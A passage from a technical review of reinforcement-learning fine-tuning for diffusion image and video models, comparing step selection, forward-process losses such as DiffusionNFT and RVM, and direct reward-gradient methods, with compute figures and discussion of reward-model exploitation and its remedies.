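AdaScope, introduced in *Do Less, Achieve More* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), is an addition to older reinforcement learning methods for diffusion models. It chooses which denoising steps to train on separately for each prompt. At each step, it estimates the finished image from the unfinished one. Training starts once the match between this estimate and the prompt, measured by CLIP, changes at a steady rate. It stops once the reward also changes at a steady rate, because later steps offer little further gain. On average, it trains from about step 5 to step 32.

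The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on simple prompts about animals, using eight H20 processors. Each pair gives the time without AdaScope and then with it.

| Method | Minutes per batch | Hours to reach PickScore 22 | Hours to reach aesthetic score 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 4.55, 2.65 | 13.2, 5.37 | 12.3, 5.16 |
| DPOK | 5.63, 3.71 | 14.0, 6.76 | 14.8, 6.98 |
| D3PO | 5.06, 3.19 | 15.9, 9.07 | 19.7, 13.5 |
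| TDPO | 6.37, 4.17 | 12.7, 7.14 | 9.45, 4.37 |

The reported 59% saving is in the time DDPO took to reach a PickScore of 22. Each batch took 42% less time, and the model needed about 30% fewer batches. The reduction in batches depends on how well the chosen steps suit the reward, so it's less certain to carry over to another model. The savings in the other seven comparisons range from 31% to 58%.

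Training on a fixed range of steps provides most of the time saving per batch. Training every prompt from step 5 to step 32 took 2.45 minutes per batch, slightly less than the adaptive version's 2.62. Yan and colleagues found that the adaptive version learned better, but a fixed range is easier to add to existing code and doesn't require scoring unfinished images. They did not test AdaScope with GRPO on flow models.

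### Fewer steps and reward hacking

Training on fewer steps can also protect the model from reward hacking. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-2.0 on all 40 steps of each sample, reward hacking set in and the images got worse within a few iterations. They switched to a subset weighted toward the high-noise steps, which determine the overall layout. The Qwen report doesn't give the size of the subset or any measurements of the effect. The training samples also came from a deterministic sampler, so the finding may not apply fully to Flow-GRPO.

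Training on all 40 steps also means learning more from each image, and a lower learning rate might have delayed the damage too. Xu and colleagues describe training on a subset of steps as slowing the exploitation of the reward. Slower exploitation gives a team more time to stop the run, but the model may be just as damaged when it reaches the same score.

The AdaScope results are better evidence that skipping steps preserves variety, because they compare models at the same reward. At a PickScore of 22, DDPO's images scored 0.624 on LPIPS, a measure of how different images look from one another. With AdaScope, the score was 0.679. Variety was higher with AdaScope in all eight comparisons in the table, so skipping steps did more than delay the loss of variety.

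Training on every step doesn't always harm image quality. Liu and colleagues trained on all ten of their steps and largely preserved it with a KL penalty. Choosing the right steps also can't make up for a reward that leaves out part of what people want. Xue and colleagues trained FLUX on only 60% of the steps, but with HPSv2.1 as the only reward, its GenEval score fell from 0.659 to 0.561. Adding a CLIP reward for matching the prompt raised it to 0.687.

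The studies disagree about the earliest steps. Yan et al. skip them because the picture has no clear structure yet and the final reward gives little information about each choice. Xu et al., Xue et al. and Li et al. all found high-noise steps valuable. The methods and noise schedules differ, so the step numbers don't correspond exactly. The studies agree more about the last steps, which both AdaScope and MixGRPO's 300-iteration run leave out. Li et al. also tried moving the window every 15 iterations, which takes it to step 23 in the same 300 iterations. Three of the four scores barely changed, but ImageReward fell from 1.629 to 1.509.

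For an image model, a reasonable first choice is therefore a four-step window that starts at the highest noise level and moves through the first 60% of the steps. A team can check this choice by running two short pilots, one with four trained steps and one with more, and comparing images from the two models at the same reward score. On the FLUX setup, 50 iterations with 14 trained steps and 50 with four would take about 195 GPU-hours, half the compute of a full MixGRPO run. The check therefore makes most sense for a team that plans to train several times.

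## Online training from finished samples

Trajectory-based methods need a sampler that adds noise, and they train on its recorded steps. Forward-process methods keep only the finished sample and its score. They add noise to the sample again, as in the original training, and the score determines whether the model is moved towards the sample or away from it. Papers on these methods report matching Flow-GRPO with up to 50 times fewer training steps, but the reduction depends heavily on the baseline.

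### How DiffusionNFT works

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, repeat five steps:

1. Generate a group of samples for each prompt, 24 in their experiments, with any sampler.
2. Score the samples and convert each raw reward R into a weight r = ½ + ½ clip((R − mean(R))/Z, −1, 1). Z sets the scale and can be the standard deviation of all rewards. An average sample gets 0.5, a very good one 1 and a very bad one 0.
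3. Mix each finished sample x_0 with new noise ε.
4. Update the model with the loss below.
5. Move the copy of the model that generates the samples part of the way towards the updated model, and discard the samples.

The loss is

L = r‖v⁺ − (ε − x_0)‖² + (1 − r)‖v⁻ − (ε − x_0)‖²

where v⁺ = v_old + β(v_θ − v_old) and v⁻ = v_old − β(v_θ − v_old)

Here v_old is the velocity that the sampling copy predicts, v_θ is the prediction of the model in training, and β is a setting. The velocity v⁻ is the mirror image of v⁺ across v_old. Training on a good sample moves v⁺ towards that sample's velocity, and the model's prediction moves in the same direction. Training on a bad sample moves v⁻ towards that sample's velocity, so the model's prediction moves in the opposite direction.

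For a single sample, the loss is lowest at

v_θ = v_old + [(2r − 1)/β] · (ε − x_0 − v_old)

When β is 1, a sample with r = 1 sets the model's target to that sample's velocity. A sample with r = 0.5 keeps the target at the model's current prediction, and one with r = 0 moves it equally far in the opposite direction. When β is 0.1, the targets are ten times as far from the current prediction, so the reward rises faster but training is less stable. The model never reaches these targets, because each update is small and averages over many samples.

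When Zheng and colleagues removed the second term of the loss, which uses the bad samples, rewards collapsed almost instantly. Results also depend on how quickly the sampling copy is updated. Replacing it with the newest model after every iteration gave fast early progress, then instability, while keeping 90% of the old copy each time made learning slow. The default is to start with full replacement and gradually increase the share kept to 50%.

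*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains with this method, *DiffusionART* (2026) builds on it, and *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends it to generators that predict an average velocity over part of the path.

### Why the path doesn't matter

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO add noise while sampling because GRPO needs a probability for each step. The DiffusionNFT loss only compares velocities, and its target, ε − x_0, depends only on the finished sample and the new noise, so the trainer can use a fast deterministic sampler. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, deterministic sampling also gave better results than sampling with added noise, especially on PickScore, which is sensitive to leftover noise in the image.

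Finished samples may also make better training targets. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in an idealised setting, trajectory methods perform a noisier version of the same regression as training on finished samples. When a sample scores well, trajectory methods pull the model towards the next recorded state, which contains fresh random noise, instead of towards the finished picture. The average direction is the same, but the individual targets vary more. The noisier targets slowed learning in ordinary pretraining on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64.

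*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much noise the sampled step adds to the target. The variance of this noise is inversely proportional to the length of the step, so it is four times as high for a step in a 40-step rollout as for one in a 10-step rollout. Training on all 40 steps would average out much of the noise but take four times as much compute. This may partly explain why cutting Flow-GRPO's training samples to 10 steps did not hurt its results.

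### One regression with different weights

Choi and colleagues also show how closely the forward-process methods are related. Their own method, reward-based velocity matching (RVM), minimises

L = ½[w‖v_θ − (ε − x_0)‖² + b‖v_θ − v_anc‖²]

The weight w is positive for good samples and negative for bad ones. The second term holds the model near an anchor, v_anc, with strength b. Particular choices of w, b and v_anc give the same updates as DiffusionNFT, AWM (Xue, Ge and colleagues) and RAM. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues, 2026) derives RAM from control theory.

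| Method | Weight w | Anchor | Anchor strength b |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | Advantage, as in GRPO | Frozen starting model | Constant |
| RAM | Raw reward | Frozen starting model | 1 |
| DiffusionNFT | 2r − 1 | Moving average of the model | β − (2r − 1) |
| RVM, default for video | Reward minus the group average, divided by the batch's standard deviation | None | 0 |

The anchor matters most for bad samples. If w is −1 and there is no anchor, the loss keeps falling as the model moves away from the sample, so it has no minimum. In DiffusionNFT, w and b always add up to a positive number, β, so every sample has a definite target. RVM's default for video lacks this safeguard and has to rely on small updates and a short run.

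The equivalence holds for updates on the same samples, but the methods can still perform differently in practice because they also differ in which model generates the samples, how they scale the loss and how well they are tuned. In a text-rendering test that Choi and colleagues cite, AWM reached 80% accuracy and DiffusionNFT 93%, although the AWM paper reports accuracy comparable to Flow-GRPO's 92%. On the video model Wan2.1, RVM scored higher than DiffusionNFT, which scored higher than RAM. On SkyReels-I2V, which animates a still image, RAM scored highest and all three were within half a point. A team choosing among them has little reason to expect the loss alone to make a large difference.

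*Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) derives trajectory and forward-process methods from one principle. According to Choi and colleagues, it attributes the gap in results to lower variance.

### The cost of one iteration

Ignoring scoring, a forward-process method takes

g_s·S + (3 + a)·N

passes per sample, where g_s and S are the guidance factor and the number of denoising steps, as before, N is the number of noise levels at which the model trains, and a is 1 if the loss needs a pass through an anchor. The trainer can choose N freely, because the noise levels don't have to match recorded steps. RAM, for example, trains on several noisy versions of each sample to spread out the cost of generating and scoring it.

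In the main speed tests, DiffusionNFT used 10 denoising steps and 10 noise levels without guidance, which takes 50 passes per sample. Flow-GRPO with 10 steps takes 80 passes per sample with guidance throughout, or 90 with a KL penalty. Without guidance, it takes 40, or 50 with the penalty. The saving per sample therefore comes from dropping guidance, not from the new loss.

In the FLUX example from the section on compute, a forward-process method with 25 steps, four noise levels and an anchor would take 41 passes, slightly more than the 37 for MixGRPO, one of the newer trajectory methods. To use much less compute than MixGRPO, the forward-process method would have to learn in fewer iterations or generate its samples in fewer steps.

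### Testing the speed-ups

DiffusionNFT reports being up to 25 times more efficient than Flow-GRPO. Across four tasks, it ran between 3 and 25 times faster.

The paper also reports that the method raised the GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting score of 0.24 is for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without guidance, and few people would use the model that way. With guidance, the same model scores 0.63 before any fine-tuning, so more than half of the rise only recovers what guidance already provided. Measured from 0.63, the method's gain is 0.35, compared with 0.32 for Flow-GRPO.

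An appendix has a fairer test, in which both methods start from the unguided model and train on one reward at a time:

| Reward | Flow-GRPO: iterations, score | DiffusionNFT: iterations, score |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 4,000, 0.97 | 1,000, 0.98 |
| Text accuracy | 1,000, 0.96 | 150, 0.97 |
| PickScore | 4,000, 23.62 | 2,000, 24.03 |

DiffusionNFT needed two to seven times fewer iterations than Flow-GRPO and scored slightly higher each time. An unguided iteration takes about as much compute with either method, so the compute saving should be similar or a little smaller. It could be larger if DiffusionNFT passed Flow-GRPO's final score well before the end of its own run. This substantial advantage is the best evidence that the forward-process loss itself speeds up learning.

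The other two methods have larger reported speed-ups, but the evidence for them is less consistent. In their introduction, Xue, Ge and colleagues report that AWM is 16.54 times faster than Flow-GRPO on GenEval, but in the caption of the figure they cite, they report 8 times fewer GPU-hours. On the same model they report speed-ups of 19 times for text and 35 times for PickScore, but on FLUX only 8.5 and 6.8 times. Bergmeister and colleagues report that RAM matched Flow-GRPO's best reward in 50, 48 and 34 times fewer training steps on GenEval, text and PickScore respectively, with slightly less compute per step.

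All these figures use Flow-GRPO as the baseline. A team that already trains with MixGRPO has made part of the saving, so it can't expect the same multiple.

### The 11.8-fold saving on video

RVM's largest claim concerns the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1. Choi and colleagues report a VBench score 4.7 points above DanceGRPO's, with 11.8 times less compute. The ratio combines three differences:

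| | RVM | DanceGRPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours per 256 videos | 5.8 | 14.5 | 2.5 |
| Videos per iteration | 256 | 512 | 2.0 |
| Iterations | 90 | 220 | 2.4 |
| Total GPU-hours | 525 | 6,171 (estimated) | 11.8 |

The three ratios multiply to about 12 rather than 11.8 because of rounding and how the team extrapolated the total. Only the first row measures how much less compute RVM needs for the same number of videos. The rest of the saving comes from generating about a fifth as many videos.

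Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they compare the runs as reported, not the time each method takes to reach the same score, so needing fewer videos doesn't establish an advantage at equal quality. DanceGRPO's VBench score comes from another paper with a different sampling protocol, and its total cost is extrapolated from measured timings. The true ratio could be lower than 11.8 if DanceGRPO came close to its final score long before iteration 220, or higher if RVM passed that score long before iteration 90. For a budget, 2.5 is the safer figure.

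Even the 2.5 depends partly on guidance. RVM takes 19 passes per video because it generates each one in 16 unguided steps and trains at one noise level without an anchor. Using guidance during sampling would raise the total to 35.

The comparisons with Flow-GRPO are less useful. On Wan2.1, the Flow-GRPO run ended at 75.91 on VBench, just below the unguided starting model's 76.02, so that comparison shows only that this run failed. In the text-rendering test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, RVM beat Flow-GRPO on all six measures. But the Flow-GRPO scores are identical to those Zheng and colleagues list for Flow-GRPO's released text model, which was trained only on text accuracy. RVM was also trained on three of the other five measures, so the fair comparison is on text accuracy, where RVM reached 95% and Flow-GRPO 92%.

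That experiment is one of the few image runs with a complete figure. It took about 41 hours on six H100s, or 246 GPU-hours, which would cost $2,500 at the on-demand price used earlier and $700 on interruptible machines.

### Training the model to work without guidance

Zheng and colleagues see guidance as a fixed version of what their loss does, with the prompted prediction serving as the good sample and the unprompted one as the bad. Training can then build the effect of guidance into the weights, so the finished model needs only one pass per step. The appendix results suggest that Flow-GRPO can do this too, since it also started from the unguided model and reached 0.97 on GenEval.

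Whether the trained model can replace the guided one depends on the rewards:

| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unguided | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 | 0.204 | −0.58 |
| Original, guided | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.279 | 0.85 |
| DiffusionNFT on GenEval alone, unguided | 0.98 | 0.36 | 21.92 | 0.251 | 0.68 |
| DiffusionNFT on five rewards, unguided | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 0.331 | 1.49 |

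Training on GenEval alone recovered only part of the improvement that guidance gives in text and general appeal. Training on five rewards (the first four in the table and CLIPScore) beat the original model with guidance on every measure, including ImageReward, which was not used in training. That run took about 1,700 iterations in several stages, with 40-step samples.

For video, the benefit over the guided model is small. RVM scored 84.13 on VBench without guidance, compared with 83.10 for the original Wan2.1 with guidance. Trained with the same rewards, DiffusionNFT scored 82.95 and RAM 81.95, both below the guided original. VBench's overall score counts visual quality four times as heavily as agreement with the prompt. RVM scored higher than the guided original on quality (86.09 against 83.72) but lower on agreement (76.28 against 80.64). With equal weights, the guided original would be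 ahead by a point.

In the breakdown, RVM scored 75.9 for showing the requested colours, compared with 91.4 for the guided original. For following a requested visual style, the guided original scored 21.4, the unguided one 21.1 and RVM 19.1, so training left the model worse at following styles than simply switching guidance off. This fits the Qwen team's observation that their image model gradually lost artistic styles when they trained it without guidance. Some reward mixtures also made the videos nearly motionless, a problem covered in the section on damage.

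A little extra compute recovers part of the lost agreement with the prompt. When Choi and colleagues used the guided original model as the anchor, the agreement score rose from 76.3 to 78.9 and the overall score fell only from 84.37 to 84.17. This adds two passes to the usual 19 per sample, and the finished model still runs without guidance.

Dropping guidance also halves the compute for every video generated later. At 16 steps, each video takes 16 passes instead of 32. The RVM run used about 440,000 passes, not counting scoring, so this saving alone would offset them after about 27,000 videos. The trained model also performs better with few sampling steps, scoring 83.69 at five steps, while the guided original fell to 73.62. A service that lets users adjust the guidance weight or list things to avoid in a negative prompt would lose those controls unless it turned guidance back on.

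### A comparison that favours trajectory training

Li and colleagues also included DiffusionNFT when they compared MixGRPO with Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. All three methods generated samples in 10 steps. DiffusionNFT trained at 10 noise levels, while MixGRPO trained on 4 steps.

| Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 0.227 | 1.163 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.313 | 0.235 | 1.494 |
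| Flow-GRPO | 0.331 | 0.232 | 1.457 |
| MixGRPO | 0.342 | 0.236 | 1.485 |

MixGRPO was clearly ahead on HPSv2.1, level on PickScore and slightly behind on ImageReward. Even Flow-GRPO beat DiffusionNFT on HPSv2.1.

The tests differ in several ways that could explain this. Zheng and colleagues measured how quickly each method reached a high score on a single reward. Li and colleagues trained on all three rewards at once and compared final scores, without reporting running times. DiffusionNFT could learn faster and still finish with a lower score on one of the three rewards.

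It is also unclear whether Li and colleagues used guidance with DiffusionNFT. They used a guidance weight of 4.5 for this model, but they also say that they ran the other methods with the best settings from the original papers, which for DiffusionNFT means no guidance. If they applied guidance, they tested DiffusionNFT outside its intended use. If they didn't, it started from a much weaker model than MixGRPO and may have needed longer training. In the five-reward run by Zheng and colleagues, DiffusionNFT reached an HPSv2.1 score of 0.331, compared with 0.279 for the guided model, so the method can achieve a larger gain than Li and colleagues found.

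In each paper, the method that did best overall was the one its team had developed and presumably tuned most carefully, so these results don't settle which method is better. The methods also need similar amounts of compute. In this setting, MixGRPO with guidance takes 44 passes per sample, or 48 with its KL penalty, while DiffusionNFT without guidance takes 50. A plan to serve the model without guidance is a better reason to choose a forward-process method, provided that the rewards cover prompt-following and style as well as appearance. For a team that plans to keep guidance, MixGRPO has the stronger evidence so far.

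## Passing gradients from the reward model into the generator

GRPO and the forward-process methods learn only from the reward model's final score. Most reward models are neural networks, so a trainer can also compute how the score would change if each pixel changed, and pass that information back into the generator. These direct-gradient methods need far fewer samples, but they use more memory and cannot use some kinds of reward. The generator can also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes within a few dozen updates.

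### A direction for every pixel

The gradient of the reward r with respect to the generator's weights θ is a product of three factors:

∂r/∂θ = (∂r/∂I) · (∂I/∂x_0) · (∂x_0/∂θ)

I is the finished image and x_0 is its latent, the compressed version that the generator works on. The first factor describes how the score responds to each pixel. The second carries this back through the decoder to the latent, and the third carries it back through the denoising steps to the weights. For a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, the first factor has 786,432 values. By contrast, GRPO uses one number per image and compares a group of images to identify which random changes helped.

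Clark, Vicol and colleagues (*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, 2023) raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's aesthetic score on 45 animal prompts more than 200 times faster than DDPO. DDPO needed 50,000 scored images to reach 7.4 out of 10. But aesthetic scores can be a poor guide to preference, and the fine-tuned model eventually produced nearly the same image every time.

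A comparison with GRPO on a preference score gives a smaller ratio. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*. DanceGRPO took 480 GPU-hours on H20 processors to raise the score from 0.289 to 0.297. ReFL, a direct-gradient method, reached 0.298 in 16 GPU-hours, one-thirtieth of the time. Both gains are small. DanceGRPO gained about five times as much on the same scorer in the MixGRPO tests, so the ratio may not hold for longer runs.

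### Why memory grows with the number of steps

GRPO can compute the update for each denoising step separately, then discard the intermediate results used in that step's backward pass. Backpropagating a reward gradient through the whole denoising chain requires these results for every step.

Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, give approximate figures for Stable Diffusion with one image at a time:

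| What the trainer does | GPU memory |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on one noise level | 20 GB |
| Backpropagation through 50 steps, all weights | 1,000 GB |
| The same with LoRA | 500 GB |
| The same with LoRA and checkpointing | 15 GB |

Checkpointing, which recomputes most intermediate results during the backward pass instead of storing them, makes the biggest difference. With LoRA and no guidance, a 50-step image then needs 50 forward passes to generate, 50 to recompute and the equivalent of 50 for the backward pass, or 150 in total. The total is about 51 if the gradient flows back through only the last step.

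Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted the whole chain into memory, but within two epochs their model produced the same image for every prompt. They then passed the gradient back through a random number of steps between 0 and 50, which gave the best results in their human evaluation.

### Training only the last steps

ReFL (reward feedback learning), which Xu and colleagues introduced alongside ImageReward, trains on one late denoising step per image. It runs the sampler without storing intermediate results, stops at a random point near the end, and predicts the finished image directly from there. The gradient passes back only through that prediction. The step must be late because earlier predictions are too rough for the reward model to score reliably.

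DRaFT, the method of Clark and colleagues, finishes the image before passing the gradient back. The DRaFT-K version passes it through only the last K steps. DRaFT-LV adds a little noise to the finished image, removes it, and repeats this with different noise, then combines the resulting gradients to make each update less random. With two repeats, DRaFT-LV learned about twice as fast as training on the last step alone and took around 10% more compute.

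The table shows HPSv2 scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4 after training on the same scorer with 50 denoising steps.

| Method | Steps the gradient passes through | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.270 |
| DRaFT | 50 | 0.303 |
| DRaFT-K | 30 | 0.312 |
| DRaFT-K | 10 | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-K | 5 | 0.350 |
| DRaFT-K | 1 | 0.347 |
| DRaFT-LV | 1, with repeats | 0.354 |
| ReFL | 1, chosen from the last 20 | 0.343 |

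Longer chains did worse because each extra step multiplies part of the gradient by another factor, and the product can grow out of control. Limiting the gradient's size recovered only part of the lost score. Truncating the chain therefore saves memory and compute and also improves the score. The larger DRaFT runs took about 8 hours on 16 of Google's TPUv4 processors, or 128 processor-hours, for 160,000 images.

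The drawback of passing gradients only through late steps is that those steps mostly decide texture and fine detail. *LeapAlign* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows examples in which FLUX keeps its original layouts after training with ReFL or DRaFT-LV. Training still affects the earlier steps, because every step uses the same weights. Clark and colleagues had to use the trained weights for at least 10 to 20 of the 50 steps before the images changed substantially.

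### LeapAlign's two-step trajectory

LeapAlign can train on early steps without keeping the whole chain in memory. It generates an image in the usual 25 steps, then picks two noise levels at random, k and a lower one, j. Two long leaps connect them to the finished image:

x̂_j = x_k − (k − j)v_θ(x_k) and x̂_0 = x_j − j·v_θ(x_j)

A single leap is less accurate than the many short steps it replaces, so the method replaces the predicted latents with the real ones but keeps the gradient path through the leaps. The reward model scores the real finished image, and the gradient passes through the network only twice, however many steps the sampler took. The method gives more weight to pairs of leaps that land closer to the real latents.

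The gradient of the finished latent has three terms:

∂x_0/∂θ = −j·∂v_θ(x_j)/∂θ − (k − j)·∂v_θ(x_k)/∂θ + α·j(k − j)·(∂v_θ(x_j)/∂x_j)·(∂v_θ(x_k)/∂θ)

The first two terms treat the leaps separately. The third describes how a change in the first leap alters the input to the second, and it is the term that can become too large. An earlier method, DRTune, removes this term. LeapAlign multiplies it by α = 0.3, which raised the HPSv2.1 score from 0.406 to 0.409. DRTune reached 0.388, so most of LeapAlign's lead comes from other parts of the method. Adding a third leap used more memory without improving the score.

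Liang and colleagues compared the methods on FLUX.1-dev. They trained separate models on GenEval-style prompts for the two GenEval columns, still using HPSv2.1 as the reward.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | GenEval position | GenEval counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.308 | 1.05 | 19.5% | 66.9% |
| MixGRPO | 0.369 | 1.62 | 24.3% | 80.0% |
| ReFL | 0.385 | 1.35 | 26.8% | 69.1% |
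| DRaFT-LV | 0.386 | 1.34 | 24.0% | 74.1% |
| LeapAlign | 0.409 | 1.51 | 30.3% | 72.5% |

LeapAlign did best on position, which supports training on early steps. But ReFL, which trains only on late steps, improved position more than MixGRPO did. MixGRPO was clearly better at counting. Its lead on ImageReward is less informative, because it was also trained on that reward. All these scores are automatic, so they don't measure which images people would prefer.

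LeapAlign's training run used 300 iterations of 64 images each on 16 GPUs. At about 29 passes per image, that is 560,000 passes, compared with 4.3 million for the MixGRPO run in the section on compute. The difference comes almost entirely from using a sixth as many images.

### Scoring video without decoding it

For video, backpropagating through the decoder can take more memory than is available, even when the gradient passes through only one denoising step. *Euphonium*, a 2026 paper on steering video generators, describes a typical compression in which each latent position covers 8 by 8 pixels across 4 frames, or 256 pixels in total. Backpropagation has to store the decoder's intermediate results for the whole clip as it is expanded to this larger size.

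A latent reward model scores the compressed clip, so it doesn't need the decoder. In *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (2025), a Tencent project, Mi, Yu and colleagues built one from the first eight blocks of the video generator Wan2.1 and a small scoring network. They trained it on clips that professional annotators had labelled for motion quality, and added varying amounts of noise to the clips so that it could also score unfinished ones. Their method for training the generator, PRFL, stops at a random denoising step, scores the latent there and passes the gradient back through that step.

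| Method | Frames scored | Peak memory | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL with decoding | 81 | Out of memory | – |
| ReFL with decoding | 1 | 55.5 GB | 72.4 seconds |
| PRFL | 81 | 66.8 GB | 51.1 seconds |

PRFL took 29% less time than the version of ReFL that decoded only the first frame, but used more memory. PRFL's memory saving is relative to decoding all 81 frames, which needed more memory than was available.

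On the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1, PRFL raised VBench's movement score from 68 to 76 and VBench-2.0's human anatomy score from 74 to 90. Ordinary fine-tuning on real videos, which PRFL also includes, raised anatomy to 85 by itself but lowered movement to 63. Training PRFL on only the last third of the steps gave 84 for anatomy and 58 for movement. Training on only the first third lowered movement to 49, so the benefit came from training across all the steps rather than from favouring early ones.

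A latent reward model works only in the latent space it was trained on, so a new base model may require a new reward model, though not necessarily new human labels. *DOLLAR* (2024) trained small latent models to imitate HPSv2 and PickScore, and the training converged within 2,000 to 3,000 iterations.

### Rewards that give no gradient

Direct-gradient methods can't use some rewards that GRPO can. A spelling rule that counts wrong letters gives no useful gradient, because a small change to a pixel usually leaves the count unchanged. A remote AI judge that returns only text gives no gradient either.

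Some of these rewards have differentiable substitutes. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) asks a vision-language model whether a video matches its prompt and uses the log-probability of the answer as the reward, which requires access to the vision-language model's internal calculations. Clark and colleagues used an object detector's confidence scores to add strawberries to pictures of fruit bowls. A latent reward model can also be trained to imitate a reward that has no gradient, as the textbook-style survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, but the generator will also learn any errors in the imitation.

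A local judge also takes memory. At two bytes per weight, an 8-billion-parameter judge needs 16 GB for its weights, plus room for the intermediate results of its backward pass. A GRPO trainer can run the same judge on a separate server and receive only the scores.

### SRPO and a measured case of reward hacking

A direct gradient pushes the image towards whatever raises the score, including the reward model's biases. Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish tones, PickScore to purple images and ImageReward to overexposed ones. To check the effect on quality, they had five people rate the images for each of 500 prompts. Every method in the table used HPSv2.1 as its reward model.

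| Training of FLUX.1-dev | H20 GPU-hours | PickScore | ImageReward | Images rated excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.67 | 1.12 | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 16 | 22.98 | 1.20 | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 24 | 22.93 | 1.18 | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 480 | 22.80 | 1.22 | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 16 | 23.03 | 1.22 | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 5.3 | 23.04 | 1.12 | 29.4% |

ReFL, DRaFT-LV, DanceGRPO and Direct-Align all raised both scores but produced fewer excellent images. DanceGRPO doesn't use the reward model's gradient, so this problem isn't unique to methods that do.

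The team tried two remedies. Direct-Align makes early steps trainable by adding known noise ε to a finished image. In flow notation, it then estimates the clean image as

x̂_0 = [x_t − Δ·ε_θ(x_t) − (t − Δ)ε] / (1 − t)

In Direct-Align, the network's noise estimate, ε_θ, accounts for only a small part Δ of the noise, and the trainer removes the rest exactly. The reward model therefore receives a clear picture even at high noise levels. In a test on 200 prompts, training only on the last quarter of the noise levels produced the most oversaturated, overly smooth or poorly detailed images. But Direct-Align alone did not raise the share of excellent images.

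SRPO keeps Direct-Align and changes the reward. It scores the same image twice, once with a desired quality such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with an unwanted one, then subtracts the second score from the first. If the reward model gives red pictures higher scores whatever the prompt, that bias raises both scores, and the subtraction removes most of it. Training took ten minutes on 32 H20 GPUs.

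The large improvement in ratings is partly because SRPO trained for realism, which the annotators then assessed. But adding realism words to the original FLUX's prompts did not close the gap, so the training did more than that change in prompts. The remedy also depends on how well the reward model has learned the added words. "Cyberpunk" was relatively rare in its training data, and training towards that style produced grid-like artefacts.

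### Keeping a latent reward model up to date

Latent reward models are especially easy to exploit because the gradient can change their inputs without passing through a decoder. *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 against a fixed latent reward model. The reward levelled off near its maximum within about 20 updates. The videos began to blur around update 15, showed grid patterns by update 24 and collapsed by update 100. Adding ordinary training on real videos slowed the damage, but after 1,000 updates VBench's movement score had still fallen from 68 to 28 while the reward had risen.

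CoRe updates the reward model's scoring network ten times for every generator update, using the generator's latest clips. The scoring network learns to rank good real videos above both these clips and poor real videos. The score stops passing a gradient to the generator once a generated clip scores as high as a matching real clip, and another loss term keeps the two clips' features close together.

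The run took about 8 H100 GPU-hours and raised the overall VBench score from 83.96 to 84.92. In the main results, the movement score rose from 68 to 87 and aesthetic quality from 60 to 64, while imaging quality fell from 68 to 64. But both runs of the complete method in the appendix scored about 59 for aesthetic quality, below the original model. The evidence that CoRe prevents collapse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes videos look better.

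Simpler precautions can also limit reward hacking. LeapAlign stops trying to increase an image's reward once it passes a threshold. Raising the HPSv2.1 threshold from 0.55 to 0.95 lowered ImageReward from 1.51 to 1.39 and slightly reduced the HPSv2.1 score. Clark and colleagues instead multiplied the trained LoRA weights by a number below 1, which moves the model partway back to the original. When they trained on HPSv2 and tested on PickScore, this scaling worked better than early stopping or a KL penalty. A team can test several multipliers on one finished model, whereas each new KL strength requires another training run.

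## Making the training samples cheaper to generate

Once a method trains on only four steps, most of the remaining compute goes into generating samples. A trainer can skip prompts that provide no training signal, screen rough candidates before generating finished ones, let samples share their early steps, or move generation to cheaper processors. Starting from a generator that needs only a few steps also helps, and *FewStepRL* (2026) adapts GRPO and forward-process training to such models.

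### Choosing prompts

GRPO learns only from differences in score within a group. Suppose all four samples for a prompt score 4. The average is also 4, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, although they took as much compute to generate as any others. This happens with prompts the model always gets right and with prompts it always gets wrong.

Nearly equal scores cause a different problem. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so rewards of 4.00, 4.00, 4.00 and 4.01 give the same advantages as rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 5 (−0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73). *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) notes that CLIP and HPSv2.1 tend to give very similar scores to images from the same prompt. Training then magnifies tiny differences that may mean nothing, which can lead to reward hacking.

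Before training Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, Xu and colleagues used the base model to generate a group of images for each candidate prompt. They discarded prompts for which the gap between the highest and lowest reward was below a threshold. They report a significant gain in efficiency but publish neither the threshold nor the size of the gain.

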